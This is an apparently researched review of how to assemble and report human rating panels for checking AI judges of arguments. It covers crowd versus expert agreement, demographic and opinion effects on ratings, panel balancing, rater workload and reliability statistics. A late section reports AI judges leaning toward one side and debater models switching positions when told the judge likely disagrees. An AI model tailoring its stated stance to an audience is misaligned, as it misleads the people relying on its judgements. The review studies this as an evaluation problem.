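That still leaves most of the crowd's shared pattern unexplained, and Narayanan doesn't identify its cause. A clerical error could have produced it. If someone had attached the crowd's scores to the wrong summaries of the same article, the crowdworkers would still agree with one another, but their scores would be unrelated to the experts' scores or to the systems. Narayanan checked that the crowd's internal agreement matched the published figures, but that check wouldn't detect such an error.

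The two panels also followed different procedures, though they received the same instructions. The experts rated everything twice and could see one another's first scores during the second round. Their agreement, corrected for chance, rose from 0.41 to 0.71. The crowdworkers rated once, without seeing anyone else's scores, and their agreement was 0.49, higher than the experts' in the first round.

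For this reason, Narayanan warns against concluding that crowdworkers do poor work. The crowdworkers here were native English speakers who had passed a screening and earned an average of $12 an hour. The comparison shows that neither panel could replace the other, but it can't separate the effect of expertise from that of the second round.

*LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) reports results for two other AI judges, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, on the same summaries. Both agreed more with the experts than with the crowd on every criterion except fluency. This extends the finding to more models but relies on the same two panels.

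### Whether AI judges side with experts

Evidence from other tasks is mixed. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compares human coders' labels from 14 papers with new labels from crowdworkers and language models, using 20 texts per paper. Average agreement with the original coders, corrected for chance, was 0.33 for the models and 0.20 for the crowdworkers. The models agreed with the coders more than the crowdworkers did in 11 of the 14 papers.

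*Whose Gold?* (2026) found the opposite in MultiPref, a dataset in which experts and crowdworkers compared the same AI-written responses. Where the expert and crowdworker majorities disagreed, all three AI judges agreed with the crowdworkers more often. Qwen3.6-35B, for example, matched the crowdworkers on 46% of these comparisons and the experts on 34%. This may be because developers often train models on paid crowdworkers' preferences, an explanation the researchers suggest but didn't test. Across the whole dataset, the judges' agreement with experts and with crowdworkers differed by only 5 to 7 percentage points, a much smaller gap than in the summary ratings.

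Researchers therefore have to check for each task whether an AI judge resembles an expert, an ordinary reader, or neither.

### Experts, students and crowdworkers judging arguments

Romberg and colleagues compared how three experts, 108 students and 102 crowdworkers had rated the same 304 online debate arguments on a three-point scale. For overall quality, chance-corrected agreement was 0.44 among the experts, 0.23 among the students and 0.14 among the crowdworkers.

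The researchers then pooled the groups in pairs and calculated agreement again. If two groups applied the same standard but one was less careful, their pooled agreement should fall between their separate figures. Experts and crowdworkers roughly fit this pattern, with a pooled agreement of 0.18. But agreement was only 0.13 for experts and students, and 0.08 for students and crowdworkers. In both cases, the pooled figure was lower than that of either group alone, which suggests that the students judged by a different standard.

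When Romberg and colleagues plotted the average scores, the crowd's followed the same general trend as the experts', while the students' had almost no relation to those of either group. If the students were more generous or more severe, that could explain only part of the difference. The students approximated expert judgement less well than the crowd did, even though they were closer to the experts in education.

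These differences limit how well any AI judge could do. Romberg and colleagues calculated that a model reproducing the experts' average scores perfectly would still miss the students' averages by 0.69 points and the crowd's by 0.43, which are large errors on a scale from 1 to 3.

How closely crowdworkers agree with experts also depends on the kind of text. Lauscher and colleagues gave both groups the same guidelines for rating three kinds of online writing. On overall quality, agreement between the two groups' average scores was 0.53 for answers on a question-and-answer site, 0.33 for restaurant reviews and 0.19 for posts on debate forums. So a panel of crowdworkers that can stand in for experts on one kind of text may be unsuitable for another.

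Clearer instructions can bring crowdworkers' ratings closer to those of experts. Lauscher and colleagues simplified an earlier study's guidelines and had new crowdworkers rate 200 of the arguments that experts had already judged. Agreement between the crowd and the experts rose from 0.43 to 0.55 for overall quality, and from 0.13 to 0.48 for reasonableness. The workers were different people, so the guidelines may not explain the whole increase. Still, researchers who can't afford experts may benefit a good deal from testing and rewriting their instructions.

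Few datasets let anyone check for such differences. Of the 103 in the survey by Romberg and colleagues, 24 kept each rater's answers, and the rest offer only combined scores. Of the 85 that used human raters, 45 gave no information about who those people were. In three datasets, the researchers removed raters who disagreed with the others, which makes agreement look higher and may remove the only people who held a minority view.

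### Raters' politics and personality

A few studies recorded more about their raters to test whether different people find different arguments persuasive. In *Argument Strength is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2017), Lukin, Anand and colleagues gave 637 crowdworkers a ten-question test of the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). The workers stated their opinion on an issue such as the death penalty, read either a balanced summary or a factual or emotional exchange from an online forum, and then stated their opinion again.

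The researchers trained software to predict whether a reader's opinion would move strongly in one direction, strongly in the other, or only a little. Guessing would be right 33% of the time. Adding the reader's personality scores raised the software's accuracy from 53% to 56% for emotional exchanges and by one percentage point for the other two kinds of text. For emotional exchanges, F1, a measure that combines false alarms and misses, rose more, from 0.44 to 0.56. Personality scores therefore helped somewhat in predicting who would respond to an emotional argument, but most of the software's success came from other information, such as the reader's initial opinion.

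Lukin and colleagues concluded that their raters were representative of the American public because the raters' average personality scores were close to published norms. That is weak evidence, since two groups can have the same average agreeableness and still differ greatly in age, education and politics.

In *Challenge or Empower* (2018), Roxanne El Baff and colleagues were mainly interested in politics. They had 24 raters, balanced between liberals and conservatives, judge the effect of 1,000 American newspaper editorials, with six raters per editorial. In a later study of similar data, they observed that conservatives were generally harder to persuade. Kornilova, Eidelman and Douglass reanalysed the editorial ratings in *An Item Response Theory Framework for Persuasion* (2022) and estimated how easily editorials in general moved each rater. Most raters were close to average, but two liberals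 were unusually open and several conservatives unusually resistant.

With only 24 people, a few of them could have produced this pattern, but it does point to a practical problem. If one editorial happens to be assigned more of the resistant raters than another, it will look less persuasive even if the two are equally good. Researchers can avoid this by having the same people rate every argument or by adjusting each score for how easily its raters are persuaded.

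Small panels can also make political groups look more united than they are. *The Moral Debater* (2022) had six people rank arguments by effectiveness. Their agreement, measured by Kendall's W (on a scale from 0 to 1), was 0.29 for all six, 0.35 for the liberals and 0.51 for the conservatives. The researchers took this as evidence that people with similar politics agree more.

However, random rankings produce a higher W in a smaller group, about 0.17 for six raters and 0.33 for three. If there were three raters on each side, the average correlation between two raters was about 0.03 for the liberals, 0.15 for the whole panel and 0.27 for the conservatives, so the liberals agreed with one another less than the whole panel did and the conservatives agreed more. Three raters are too few to represent a political movement.

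### How much demographics explain

Balancing a panel on age, gender and education may not be enough to make it representative, because such characteristics may explain little of the variation in raters' judgements. In *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, Hu and Collier (2024) analysed ten datasets where people had rated short texts for qualities such as toxicity, politeness or irony. The raters' recorded characteristics explained at most 10.6% of the variation in the ratings, and less than 5% in seven of the datasets. In a US election survey, by contrast, personal characteristics together with political attitudes and behaviour explained 72% of the variation in how people voted for president.

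More recent work suggests that some earlier findings about demographics were too strong. Maurer and colleagues reanalysed four datasets on offensive and hateful language with a statistical model that allows for some individuals being harsher than others. Each person rates many texts, so if ten women happen to be harsh raters and each judges 50 comments, their 500 harsh ratings can look like strong evidence of a gender difference. In the two datasets that the researchers analysed in full, no rater characteristic had a clear effect by itself once the model allowed for individual harshness.

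Combinations of characteristics sometimes affected ratings. In one dataset, older conservatives gave lower hate-speech ratings than younger conservatives, while older liberals gave higher ratings than younger liberals. However, these effects weren't very stable. When the researchers split another dataset's raters into two demographically similar halves, only about half of the effects appeared in both. Two panels that match the same population demographically may therefore give different ratings.

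Other recent studies do find demographic differences. In *P1SCO* (2026), gender, age, nationality, political ideology and personality all helped predict how people labelled social interactions on Instagram, YouTube and Reddit. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) reports that ethnicity and gender were consistently linked to polarised ratings of toxic language. But statistically clear effects can still be small. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), a study of posts about US elections, the strongest link was between raters' ideology and whether they labelled a post as speculation, at 0.27 on a scale where 1 is a perfect association. The links with education and place of residence were 0.15 or less.

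The effect of politics also depends on the question. *Investigating Vaccine Buyer's Remorse* (2026) had Democrats, Republicans and independents label social media comments about COVID-19 vaccines. Party affiliation influenced whom or what they thought a comment was about, but not whether they thought its author had been vaccinated or regretted it. Even on the first question, Democrats and Republicans agreed with each other as much as raters across the whole panel did.

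Raters' views on the topic are likely to be more informative than their demographics. The closest test comes from a third dataset that Maurer and colleagues analysed, in which raters also said whether each comment was fine to see and whether a website should remove it. These two answers were the only rater characteristics that predicted toxicity ratings on their own in all three samples. This slightly exaggerates how informative raters' views are, because wanting a comment removed is close to calling it toxic. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) also found that short descriptions of raters' values carried more information about their answers than demographics did in four of five datasets.

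Demographics could matter little once raters' opinions on the topic are known, because they may affect ratings mainly through those opinions. Suppose age correlates at 0.3 with support for a plastics ban, and support correlates at 0.4 with ratings of an argument for the ban. If age affects ratings only through support, it will correlate with them at 0.12 and explain 1.4% of their variation, while support explains 16%. Age would then add nothing to a prediction of ratings that already uses support.

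Small demographic effects can matter when a study reports scores on a scale. If the difference between two equally large groups explains 5% of the variation in scores, their averages are about 0.45 standard deviations apart. A panel with too many people from one group would then score every argument too high or too low. The imbalance would change which of two arguments scores higher only if the groups differed more on one argument than on the other, as they might if older readers cared more about sea life and younger ones about evidence from existing bans.

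Such differences may be hard to predict. Sirotkina (2026), *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder*, analysed about 82,000 ratings of political images by 5,575 American adults and found that different social or political divisions mattered for different images. Most of the other evidence concerns offensive language, and demographics could matter either more or less for arguments. It would be safest to record a few basic characteristics, ask raters about the topic itself, and test whether groups prefer different arguments before combining their votes.

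### What a report should state about its panel

Romberg and colleagues recommend publishing individual ratings and basic information about raters, within the limits of privacy rules. Narayanan adds that any figure for an AI judge's agreement with people should name the panel behind it. A reader can interpret such a figure much more easily if the report states:

- whom the raters were meant to represent, or what standard they were meant to apply
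- where and when the researchers recruited them, and how much they paid
- every filter, and how many people it excluded, including anyone removed for disagreeing with the others
- what "expert" means, since a lawyer and a specialist in argument theory know different things
- what instructions and training the raters received, and whether they saw one another's answers
- the panel's make-up by age, gender, education, country, first language and, for political topics, politics, with the number of people in each group
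- the raters' opinions on the topics they judged
- how many people rated each argument, and whether every important group was among them
- each rater's individual answers under an anonymous code, with separate results for each panel if there was more than one

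## Measuring and balancing raters' prior opinions

People tend to rate an argument more highly when they already accept its conclusion, even if researchers ask only about the argument's quality. A panel that mostly supports a plastics ban may therefore prefer a weak argument for the ban to a strong one against it. An AI judge that chose the strong argument would then look mistaken.

### How much agreement with the conclusion matters

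Calvin Deans-Browne and Henrik Singmann, psychologists at University College London, measured this effect in three online experiments, which they report in *For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality* (2025). Participants rated eight political claims, such as "Abortions should be legal in the US", on a seven-point scale from extremely false to extremely true. They also read one short argument about each claim and rated its quality on a six-point scale. The first two experiments used good arguments, which offered statistical or causal evidence, and bad ones, which had flaws such as circular reasoning or an appeal to authority. A separate group of 49 people had compared the arguments side by side to check that the good ones seemed better.

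In *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* (Hedrih, 2025), participants gave the good arguments higher ratings, but their own beliefs affected the ratings more. In the first experiment, the effect of agreeing with an argument was roughly three times the effect of its quality. A later paper by the same team gives a ratio of about 2.5.

Everyone in the first experiment stated their beliefs before rating the arguments, which might have suggested to them that their beliefs were relevant. In the second experiment, half the participants rated the arguments first, and the results were the same.

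The third experiment had nearly equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. Some of its arguments were inconsistent, mixing evidence for the conclusion with evidence against it. On each topic, the left-leaning and right-leaning versions of these arguments used essentially the same sentences in a different order, with opposite conclusions. Participants on both sides gave higher ratings to the version that matched their own political leaning.

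The team has since replicated the finding twice with other American participants. *Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority* (Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues, 2024) analysed ratings from 152 people, after excluding 34 who had failed attention checks. *Differential Memory for Belief-Congruent versus Belief-Incongruent Arguments* (Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues, 2025) still found the effect among 112 people who were told to judge how well the evidence supported the conclusion.

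| Study | Good arguments compared with | Effect of quality | Effect of belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, 152 raters | Appeals to authority | 1.45 | 1.95 |
| 2024, 152 raters | Inconsistent arguments | 0.79 | 1.95 |
| 2025, 112 raters | Inconsistent arguments | 0.68 | 1.20 |

The effects are in points on the six-point quality scale. The effect of belief is the difference between raters at opposite ends of the belief scale. In the 2024 study, each step on the belief scale changed a rating by about 0.325 points. If a mild supporter and a mild opponent were two steps apart, their ratings would differ by only about 0.65 points, which is less than either effect of quality in that study. The three-to-one ratio therefore depends on how extreme the raters' opinions are and how bad the flawed arguments are.

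### Ideology and votes in online debates

Opinions also predict how people judge real debates. Durmus and Cardie (2019), in *Exploring the Role of Prior Beliefs for Argument Persuasion*, collected 67,315 debates from debate.org, where two users argued over a claim and other users voted. In political debates between a liberal and a conservative, they tried to predict which debater each liberal or conservative voter would give more points. Always guessing the more common result was right 51% of the time. Software given only which debater shared the voter's ideology was right 80% of the time. Software given only features of the debaters' language, such as politeness and rhetorical questions, was right 60% of the time, and using both kinds of information raised this to 82%.

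Part of this gap arises because software that sees only the text has to make the same prediction for every voter in a debate, so it must be wrong about some of them whenever they disagree. Even perfect software of this kind could have reached only 75%. Features such as the number of exclamation marks are also poor measures of whether an argument is sound, so the 60% doesn't measure how much good arguments matter.

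Ideology had less of an advantage over language as a predictor among people who changed their minds. In debates about religion between users of different faiths or none, Durmus and Cardie predicted which side had persuaded the voters who changed their stance. Ideology and language each gave 65% accuracy, compared with 56% for always guessing the more common result.

Longpré, Durmus and Cardie (2019), in *Persuasion of the Undecided*, then studied about 7,000 changes of mind across all the site's topics. Here language predicted the winning side better than information about the voters did (about 67% to 61%). They suspect that voters' ideology and opinions are less informative outside politics and religion. They also selected votes by whether the voter had changed sides, without requiring the debaters to be ideological opponents, which may have made ideology less predictive.

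None of these figures shows that ideology caused the votes. Voters could see the debaters' profiles, so some conservatives may have voted for a debater because he or she was conservative, not because the argument was. Voters also chose which debates to vote on, and a debater may have attracted like-minded voters who differed from other users in many ways.

The belief-consistency experiments avoid these two problems, because the researchers decided which arguments each person read and showed them without author profiles. But the researchers didn't assign people's beliefs, so something that tends to accompany a belief, such as knowledge of the topic, could account for part of the effect.

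### When it is reasonable to doubt opposing evidence

Prior opinions can influence ratings without making them biased. Suppose a marine biologist who has read fifty studies of plastic waste comes across an argument citing one study that found no harm. She has good reason to suspect a flaw in the study before she changes her mind. A reader who knows nothing about the subject has no such reason and may reasonably rate the argument more highly.

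Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) showed in *Belief polarization is not always irrational* that two reasonable people can disagree more after seeing the same evidence. For example, a study that finds a vaccine safe is consistent with believing that vaccines are safe and scientists are honest, but also with believing that vaccines are dangerous and scientists manipulate their data.

Gelpí, León-Villagrá and colleagues (2025), in *Resource-rational belief revision can mitigate as well as amplify polarization*, repeated an earlier test of this idea with 314 American adults. A patient had one of two types of invented disease, each with two variants, and participants saw a graph of how common each variant was. One type was more common in the graph shown to half the participants, and the other type was more common in the graph shown to the rest. Two imperfect tests then gave conflicting results. In one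 condition, the first test pointed to a common variant of the type the participant already thought likelier, and the second pointed to a rare variant of the other type, so the first was more likely to be right.

By the rules of probability, someone who began 65% sure of one type should have ended up 83% sure, while someone who had seen the opposite graph should have become equally sure of the other type. About 45% of participants in this condition became more confident, compared with 31% in a control group. The average change in confidence did not differ significantly from the control group's, so people moved apart less than they should have. Because the disease was invented, participants had no loyalty to either type, so at least some divergence can occur without such loyalty.

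Baccini and Hartmann (2022), in *The Myside Bias in Argument Evaluation*, apply similar reasoning to ratings of arguments. In their model, an argument prompts the reader to check how well its conclusion fits her other beliefs, and she treats a good fit as further evidence. Let x be how likely the argument is to be true if the claim is false, divided by how likely it is to be true if the claim is true. A smaller x means stronger support for the claim. A reader who gives the claim a probability of b behaves as if x were

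x′ = x · 2(1 − b)^γ / (b^γ + (1 − b)^γ)

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that controls how strongly prior opinion affects the result. Take γ = 0.5 and an argument that a neutral reader considers twice as likely to be true if the claim is true (x = 0.5). A reader who is already 80% sure of the claim will treat the argument as three times as likely (x′ = 0.33). A reader who gives the claim only a 20% chance will treat it as one and a half times as likely (x′ = 0.67).

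This defence fails if the reader counts the same evidence twice. The fit with her other beliefs probably helped to form her opinion, and if she counts it again each time she reads an argument, she will become too confident. The model also makes the order of arguments matter. With γ = 0.5, a neutral reader who reads two equally strong opposing arguments ends up 55% sure of the claim if the supporting argument comes first and 46% sure if it comes second. It's hard to see why reading order should make two people with the same starting opinion and the same evidence disagree.

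Having good grounds for a belief doesn't justify rating every argument for it highly. A circular argument gives no reason to accept its conclusion, even if the conclusion is true. People who hold a belief mainly because their party holds it also have much weaker grounds than the marine biologist for doubting opposing evidence.

Readers may also apply different standards to the two sides. Edwards and Smith (1996, *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*) found that people spent longer examining arguments that conflicted with their beliefs, tried harder to refute them and judged them weaker. Extra scrutiny of a surprising claim is sensible, but readers who look for flaws only in opposing arguments will miss flaws in the arguments they like.

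Favoring one version of an inconsistent argument in Deans-Browne and Singmann's third experiment may be reasonable rather than pure bias, even though both versions contained the same evidence. A left-leaning reader may believe the left-leaning sentences and doubt the others, which gives her some reason to think the evidence better supports the left-leaning conclusion. Her rating still reveals more about her beliefs than about the text.

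Ratings will depend on who is on the panel, whether or not the raters are reasonable. A panel that represents an audience should have the same mix of opinions as that audience. When raters act as examiners instead, the influence of their opinions is usually an error that researchers should try to remove.

### How an unbalanced panel can reverse a result

Raters' prior opinions can distort scores enough to rank a flawed argument above a good one. Suppose raters give an argument 0.5 points for being good and another 1.5 if they agree with its conclusion. They compare a flawed argument for the popular view with a good argument for the opposing view. If a share p of the panel holds the popular view and the rest hold the other, the flawed argument will average 1.5p points and the good one 0.5 + 1.5(1 − p), so the flawed argument will score higher when p is more than two-thirds.

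| Share holding the popular view | Flawed argument, popular side | Good argument, other side | Higher average | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | 1.25 | Good argument | Tie |
| 60% | 0.90 | 1.10 | Good argument | Flawed argument |
| 70% | 1.05 | 0.95 | Flawed argument | Flawed argument |

As the share of raters who hold the popular view grows, the flawed argument wins a majority vote before it wins on average score. These raters give the flawed argument 1.5 points and the good one 0.5, so they all vote for the flawed one, which wins the vote once they make up more than half the panel. It needs a larger share of them to win on average score because the other raters have a stronger preference, giving the good argument 2 points and the flawed one none.

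The average would be harder to reverse with the effects from the two replications. If every rater had an extreme opinion, the 2024 figures imply that an appeal to authority for the popular view would outscore a good argument against it only when about 87% of raters held that view. For an inconsistent argument, the threshold is 78%, based on the 2025 figures. If opinions were mild enough for agreement to matter less than quality, the average would never reverse.

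In the invented example, a panel in which 70% of raters favor one side would mark an AI judge wrong for choosing the good argument. An AI judge that ignored quality and always chose the popular side would match the panel.

### Remedies and their costs

Researchers need to record raters' prior opinions to correct for them. If they ask after the ratings, the arguments may already have changed some raters' minds. Asking beforehand avoids this but might make raters more conscious of their opinions, although the second belief-consistency experiment found no sign that the order mattered. Asking in a separate session a few days earlier would make the link between the opinion questions and the ratings less obvious, but some raters wouldn't return. Researchers should use a scale rather than a yes-or-no question, because strong opinions affect ratings more than mild ones.

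Recruiting only neutral raters would exclude many of the people that a campaign needs to understand, and it may not remove the bias from prior opinions. Baccini and Hartmann cite research in which people who were neutral on a topic tended not to show this bias, but people who call themselves undecided may still lean one way. In the study by Longpré and colleagues, software used information about undecided voters to predict which side would win them over, with 61.5% accuracy. Without the similarity between the voters' and debaters' opinions on other issues, accuracy fell to 59.0%, close to the 57.4% from always guessing the more common result.

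Researchers can balance a panel by recruiting equal numbers of supporters and opponents of a claim. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) did this with judges who held opposing beliefs about COVID-19. Balancing is harder with several topics, because a panel split evenly on abortion may not be split evenly on plastics.

Recruiting equal numbers of supporters and opponents may not be enough, so researchers also need to balance the strength of raters' opinions. Suppose the supporters are mild, one step above the middle of the belief scale, while the opponents are extreme, three steps below it. With the 2024 estimates, arguments against the claim would still have an advantage of about 0.65 points over equally good arguments for it.

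If opponents are hard to find, researchers can give each of their ratings more weight, but this makes the result less precise. A panel of 70 supporters and 30 opponents, weighted so that each side counts equally, is about as precise as an evenly split panel of 84. With 90 supporters and 10 opponents, the equivalent is only 36. The ten opponents' ratings would then account for half the result, so one careless rater among them could distort it a lot.

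A balanced panel is also the wrong choice for predicting the reactions of an unbalanced audience.

Raters can compare two arguments for the same side, as in Habernal and Gurevych's 2016 dataset. If a rater's agreement with that side adds the same number of points to both arguments, it can't change which one the rater prefers. Even a panel made up entirely of supporters could then identify the better argument.

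Comparing only arguments for the same side teaches researchers nothing about how the AI judge handles arguments from opposing sides, where its own leanings would matter most. Raters' opinions can also still affect same-side comparisons. Raters who strongly oppose the conclusion may give both arguments the lowest score, which hides any difference between them. Someone who supports a plastics ban because of marine wildlife may prefer the argument about sea life, while a supporter worried about whether the policy is practical may prefer the one about existing bans.

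Researchers can choose unfamiliar topics, on which raters are less likely to have strong opinions. This is partly why Anthropic chose less polarised issues for its 2024 study. If the subject is invented, researchers can also supply the starting beliefs, as Gelpí and colleagues did with invented diseases. This doesn't give complete control, since their participants put the probability of the more common type at 72% on average instead of the correct 65%.

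An AI judge that matches human raters on the ethics of space exploration may not match them on abortion, where both may have firm leanings. Raters who know little about a topic may also be worse at spotting false premises. Unfamiliar topics are therefore more useful for testing whether a judge recognises good reasoning than for predicting how people will react to a political campaign.

Researchers can adjust for prior opinions statistically by estimating how much each step of agreement with the claim adds to a rating, then calculating what a neutral rater would have given. This keeps all the data, but it needs raters with a range of opinions. If nobody on the panel opposes the claim, researchers have to extrapolate how opponents would have responded.

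Models that estimate each person's tendencies also need many judgements per person. *An Item Response Theory Framework for Persuasion* limited its analysis of debate.org votes to audience members who had responded to at least ten debates. Most paid raters could provide that many judgements, but the task would take longer.

The choice of statistical model can change the conclusion about how prior beliefs affect ratings. Deans-Browne and Singmann (2023), in *Investigating the belief bias in everyday political reasoning*, analysed one set of ratings in two ways. A linear model showed no evidence that people's beliefs affected how well they distinguished good arguments from bad ones. The second analysis reduced the ratings to two categories and measured this ability separately from raters' general leniency. It suggested that people with stronger beliefs were better at distinguishing the arguments.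 If so, subtracting a fixed number of points for agreement won't fully correct the ratings.

When comparing arguments on opposing sides, it would be sensible to record raters' opinions beforehand, recruit enough raters on each side, and report each group's ratings separately before combining them. Readers could then see whether the result depends on the mix of opinions. If the aim is only to test whether an AI judge recognises the better argument, comparing arguments on the same side is cheaper and needs fewer assumptions.

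### What counts as an AI judge's prior opinion

An AI judge may also favour one side, whether or not it has beliefs in the human sense. Its "prior opinion" could mean the position it states before reading any arguments, or a tendency to score one side's arguments higher when both sides argue equally well. Researchers should measure both, because a model might refuse to state an opinion on abortion and still score one side's arguments higher.

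In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) measured four models' stated positions on 300 moral dilemmas and contested questions. They asked each model every question five times and treated its most common answer as its position. They then reworded the questions and discarded any that at least one model answered inconsistently. Only 145 questions remained, so a single wording is a poor way to establish a model's opinion.

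The models rarely changed their answers when the wording stayed the same, but the prompt instructed them to take a clear stance and avoid neutrality. A model with only a slight preference could give the same answer every time, so repeating the question measures how consistent its answers are but not how strong its preference is. Carro and colleagues describe their own measure as relatively weak. A better test might use several wordings and have the models answer on the human raters' seven-point scale, with neutral answers allowed.

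The models then debated one another before an AI judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku. All four were more persuasive when they defended the positions they had stated earlier. This could mean that models argue better for what they believe, but those positions may also have been easier to defend. In one scenario, for example, the models debated whether a judge should accept a bribe. Haiku may also have shared the debaters' views.

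Another result makes that last possibility more plausible. GPT-5 compared individual arguments that each model had written for and against its own stated position, and generally rated the opposing arguments clearer and more relevant. So the debaters' greater success when arguing their own side doesn't seem to have come from clearer arguments.

Haiku chose the same side of a question in 78% to 86% of its verdicts, depending on the format, even when the debaters changed. Carro and colleagues think Haiku's prior beliefs substantially influenced these verdicts. But they didn't measure its position beforehand, and a neutral judge would also keep choosing the same side if that side had the better case.

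Researchers could separate these explanations by giving an AI judge the same kind of test Deans-Browne and Singmann gave people. The judge would score good and flawed arguments for both sides, one at a time and several times each. Suppose it gives a good argument for a plastics ban 5 points and a flawed one 4, but gives a good argument against the ban 4 points and a flawed one 3. It is then adding one point for quality and one for supporting the ban. Mirrored arguments, which use the same sentences to reach opposite conclusions, would be especially useful because neither side could have better evidence. The prompt could also tell the judge to assume that every factual statement is true, so that its knowledge of the topic affects the scores less.

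The test should use the same prompt as the real judging task, because context can change the position a model takes. When Carro and colleagues told models that the person judging the debate was likely to disagree with them, the models often chose to defend the other side.

Once researchers know which way the panel and the AI judge lean, they can look separately at pairs where the better argument supports the side both favour less. If the panel and the AI judge agree on those pairs, it may only be because they share an opinion.

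## Setting workload, panel size and quality checks

Suppose researchers want 16 votes on each of 50 pairs of arguments, or 800 judgements in total. They could ask 16 people to judge all 50 pairs, 80 people to judge ten each, or 800 people to judge one each. Every pair gets 16 raters under all three plans, but the workload per person ranges from one pair to 50. The number of raters per pair determines how steady each pair's result is. The workload affects how carefully people judge and how much a few individuals can sway the overall result.

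### How many arguments one rater should judge

Tired raters may skim or repeat an earlier answer. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) cites a dataset in Hausa, Igbo and Yorùbá whose raters agreed less in later batches, though its creators didn't investigate why. An abstract in *Conference on Foundations and Advances of Machine Learning in Official Statistics* (2024), from Destatis, Germany's federal statistics office, describes people labelling tweets in random batches of 50. They were less likely to call a tweet hateful or offensive the later it came in its batch, possibly because they were tired or had become harder to shock.

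Shorter sessions seem safer. In *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation* (Gienapp, Hagen and colleagues, 2025), crowdworkers took about 25 minutes to compare 15 pairs of answers to search queries on seven criteria. Chance-corrected agreement was 0.19 for the first seven pairs and 0.20 for the rest. There was therefore no sign that raters became careless, although this test would miss a change that affected all of them equally.

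A rater's standard can also drift. For *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two people labelled examples of a rhetorical device in research papers, and 80 examples appeared twice without their knowledge. The first rater gave the same label both times in 61 cases and the second in 67. The second rater called 5.6% of recent examples annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second batch, labelled on a different day. The rate was flat within each batch, so the break between sessions seems to have mattered more than the length of either session.

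The previous item can affect a rating too. One rater for *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) noticed that a text seemed more objective when it followed several highly subjective ones. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017) found in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations* that a poor item could push the next score up or down, so researchers can't simply subtract a standard correction.

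Raters also need time to learn what range of quality to expect. In *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (2022), 240 workers scored five items, with two workers for each of the 120 possible orders. Scores were closer together at the start. The two worst items scored lower when they came later, and the best scored somewhat higher. An excellent argument may therefore lose points if it comes first. Showing raters a few good and bad arguments before they start should reduce this effect.

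The order of questions about a single item can change raters' answers. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) cites an experiment in which people labelled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when asked about hate speech first, but 39.3% when asked about offensive language first. Similarly, judging an argument's logic first may change how a rater judges its persuasiveness.

When arguments share a topic, reading one can also affect how a rater judges the next. A fact about turtles may impress a rater in the first pair and bore her by the fifth, and a good rebuttal may weaken later arguments that ignore it. In the plastics study by Bamberger and colleagues, all ten of a rater's pairs were about the same ban. The study used ten fixed sets of pairs, with each pair in two sets, so about 29 people saw a given pair alongside the same nine others. Any carry-over within a set would have affected many of those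 people in similar ways. Drawing a new random selection for each rater would spread these effects more evenly.

For short arguments, 10 to 15 pairs in one sitting is a reasonable workload. Some studies ask for far fewer. In Robinson and colleagues' study of debates, for example, crowd workers made three comparisons each. A judge who has to read whole debates may manage only one or a few. Randomising the order of pairs separately for each rater is especially important when an AI judge receives each pair in a separate prompt, because the model, unlike the rater, then has no previous pair to influence it.

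### Why 800 judgements are worth fewer than 800

One person's judgements tend to resemble each other. A rater who likes statistics will favour arguments that use them in pair after pair, so researchers learn less from her tenth judgement than from a new rater's first.

Suppose researchers want to know how often raters side with the AI judge, and lasting differences between raters account for 10% of the variation in whether they do. If each rater judges m pairs, the equivalent number of independent judgements is the total divided by 1 + (m − 1) × 0.1. If 80 raters judge ten pairs each, their 800 judgements are equivalent to about 421 independent ones. If 16 raters judge all 50 pairs, their 800 judgements are equivalent to only about 136.

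Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured the effect of ignoring the fact that the same people rate many conversations. They used real ratings to simulate two AI models, one of which matched people's answers better, and tested whether the difference was statistically significant. In one dataset, the same 123 people had rated the safety of 350 conversations. With 5,000 judgements, the p-value (how often chance alone would produce such a large difference) was 0.045 when the simulation kept the same raters across conversations. It fell to 0.019 when the simulation treated each conversation's raters as a separate group, which made the evidence look stronger than it was.

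In another dataset, the same group of people rated all 20 comments in a batch. Keeping those batches together in the simulation multiplied the number of judgements needed for a significant result by two to five, depending on the measure.

Researchers can allow for this dependence by resampling both raters and pairs, a method known as a two-way cluster bootstrap. With 80 raters and 50 pairs, it works as follows:

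1. Draw 80 raters at random from the 80, allowing repeats, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Draw 50 pairs from the 50 in the same way.
3. Weight each judgement by the number of times its rater came up multiplied by the number of times its pair did.
4. Recalculate the AI judge's agreement with the raters.
5. Repeat thousands of times, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

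Bamberger and colleagues applied a version of this method to their AI judge's comparisons, because each argument appeared in about 15 to 25 of them. Using it for human judgements requires a code that identifies each rater across pairs.

### How many raters each argument needs

Averaging several raters cancels out some of their individual differences. The *Spearman–Brown formula* predicts how much reliability improves with k raters per item:

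Rₖ = kR₁ / (1 + (k − 1)R₁)

R₁, the reliability of a single rater, is the share of the variation in individual ratings that comes from differences between the arguments, as this population sees them. The rest, 1 − R₁, comes from personal taste, carelessness and chance. Averaging k raters leaves the variation between arguments unchanged and divides the rest by k. The reliability of the average is therefore R₁ / (R₁ + (1 − R₁)/k), which is the same formula written another way.

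If R₁ is 0.2, seven raters give a reliability of 1.4 / 2.2, or 0.64, and sixteen give 3.2 / 4, or 0.80. Each further gain takes more raters, and reaching 0.90 would take 36.

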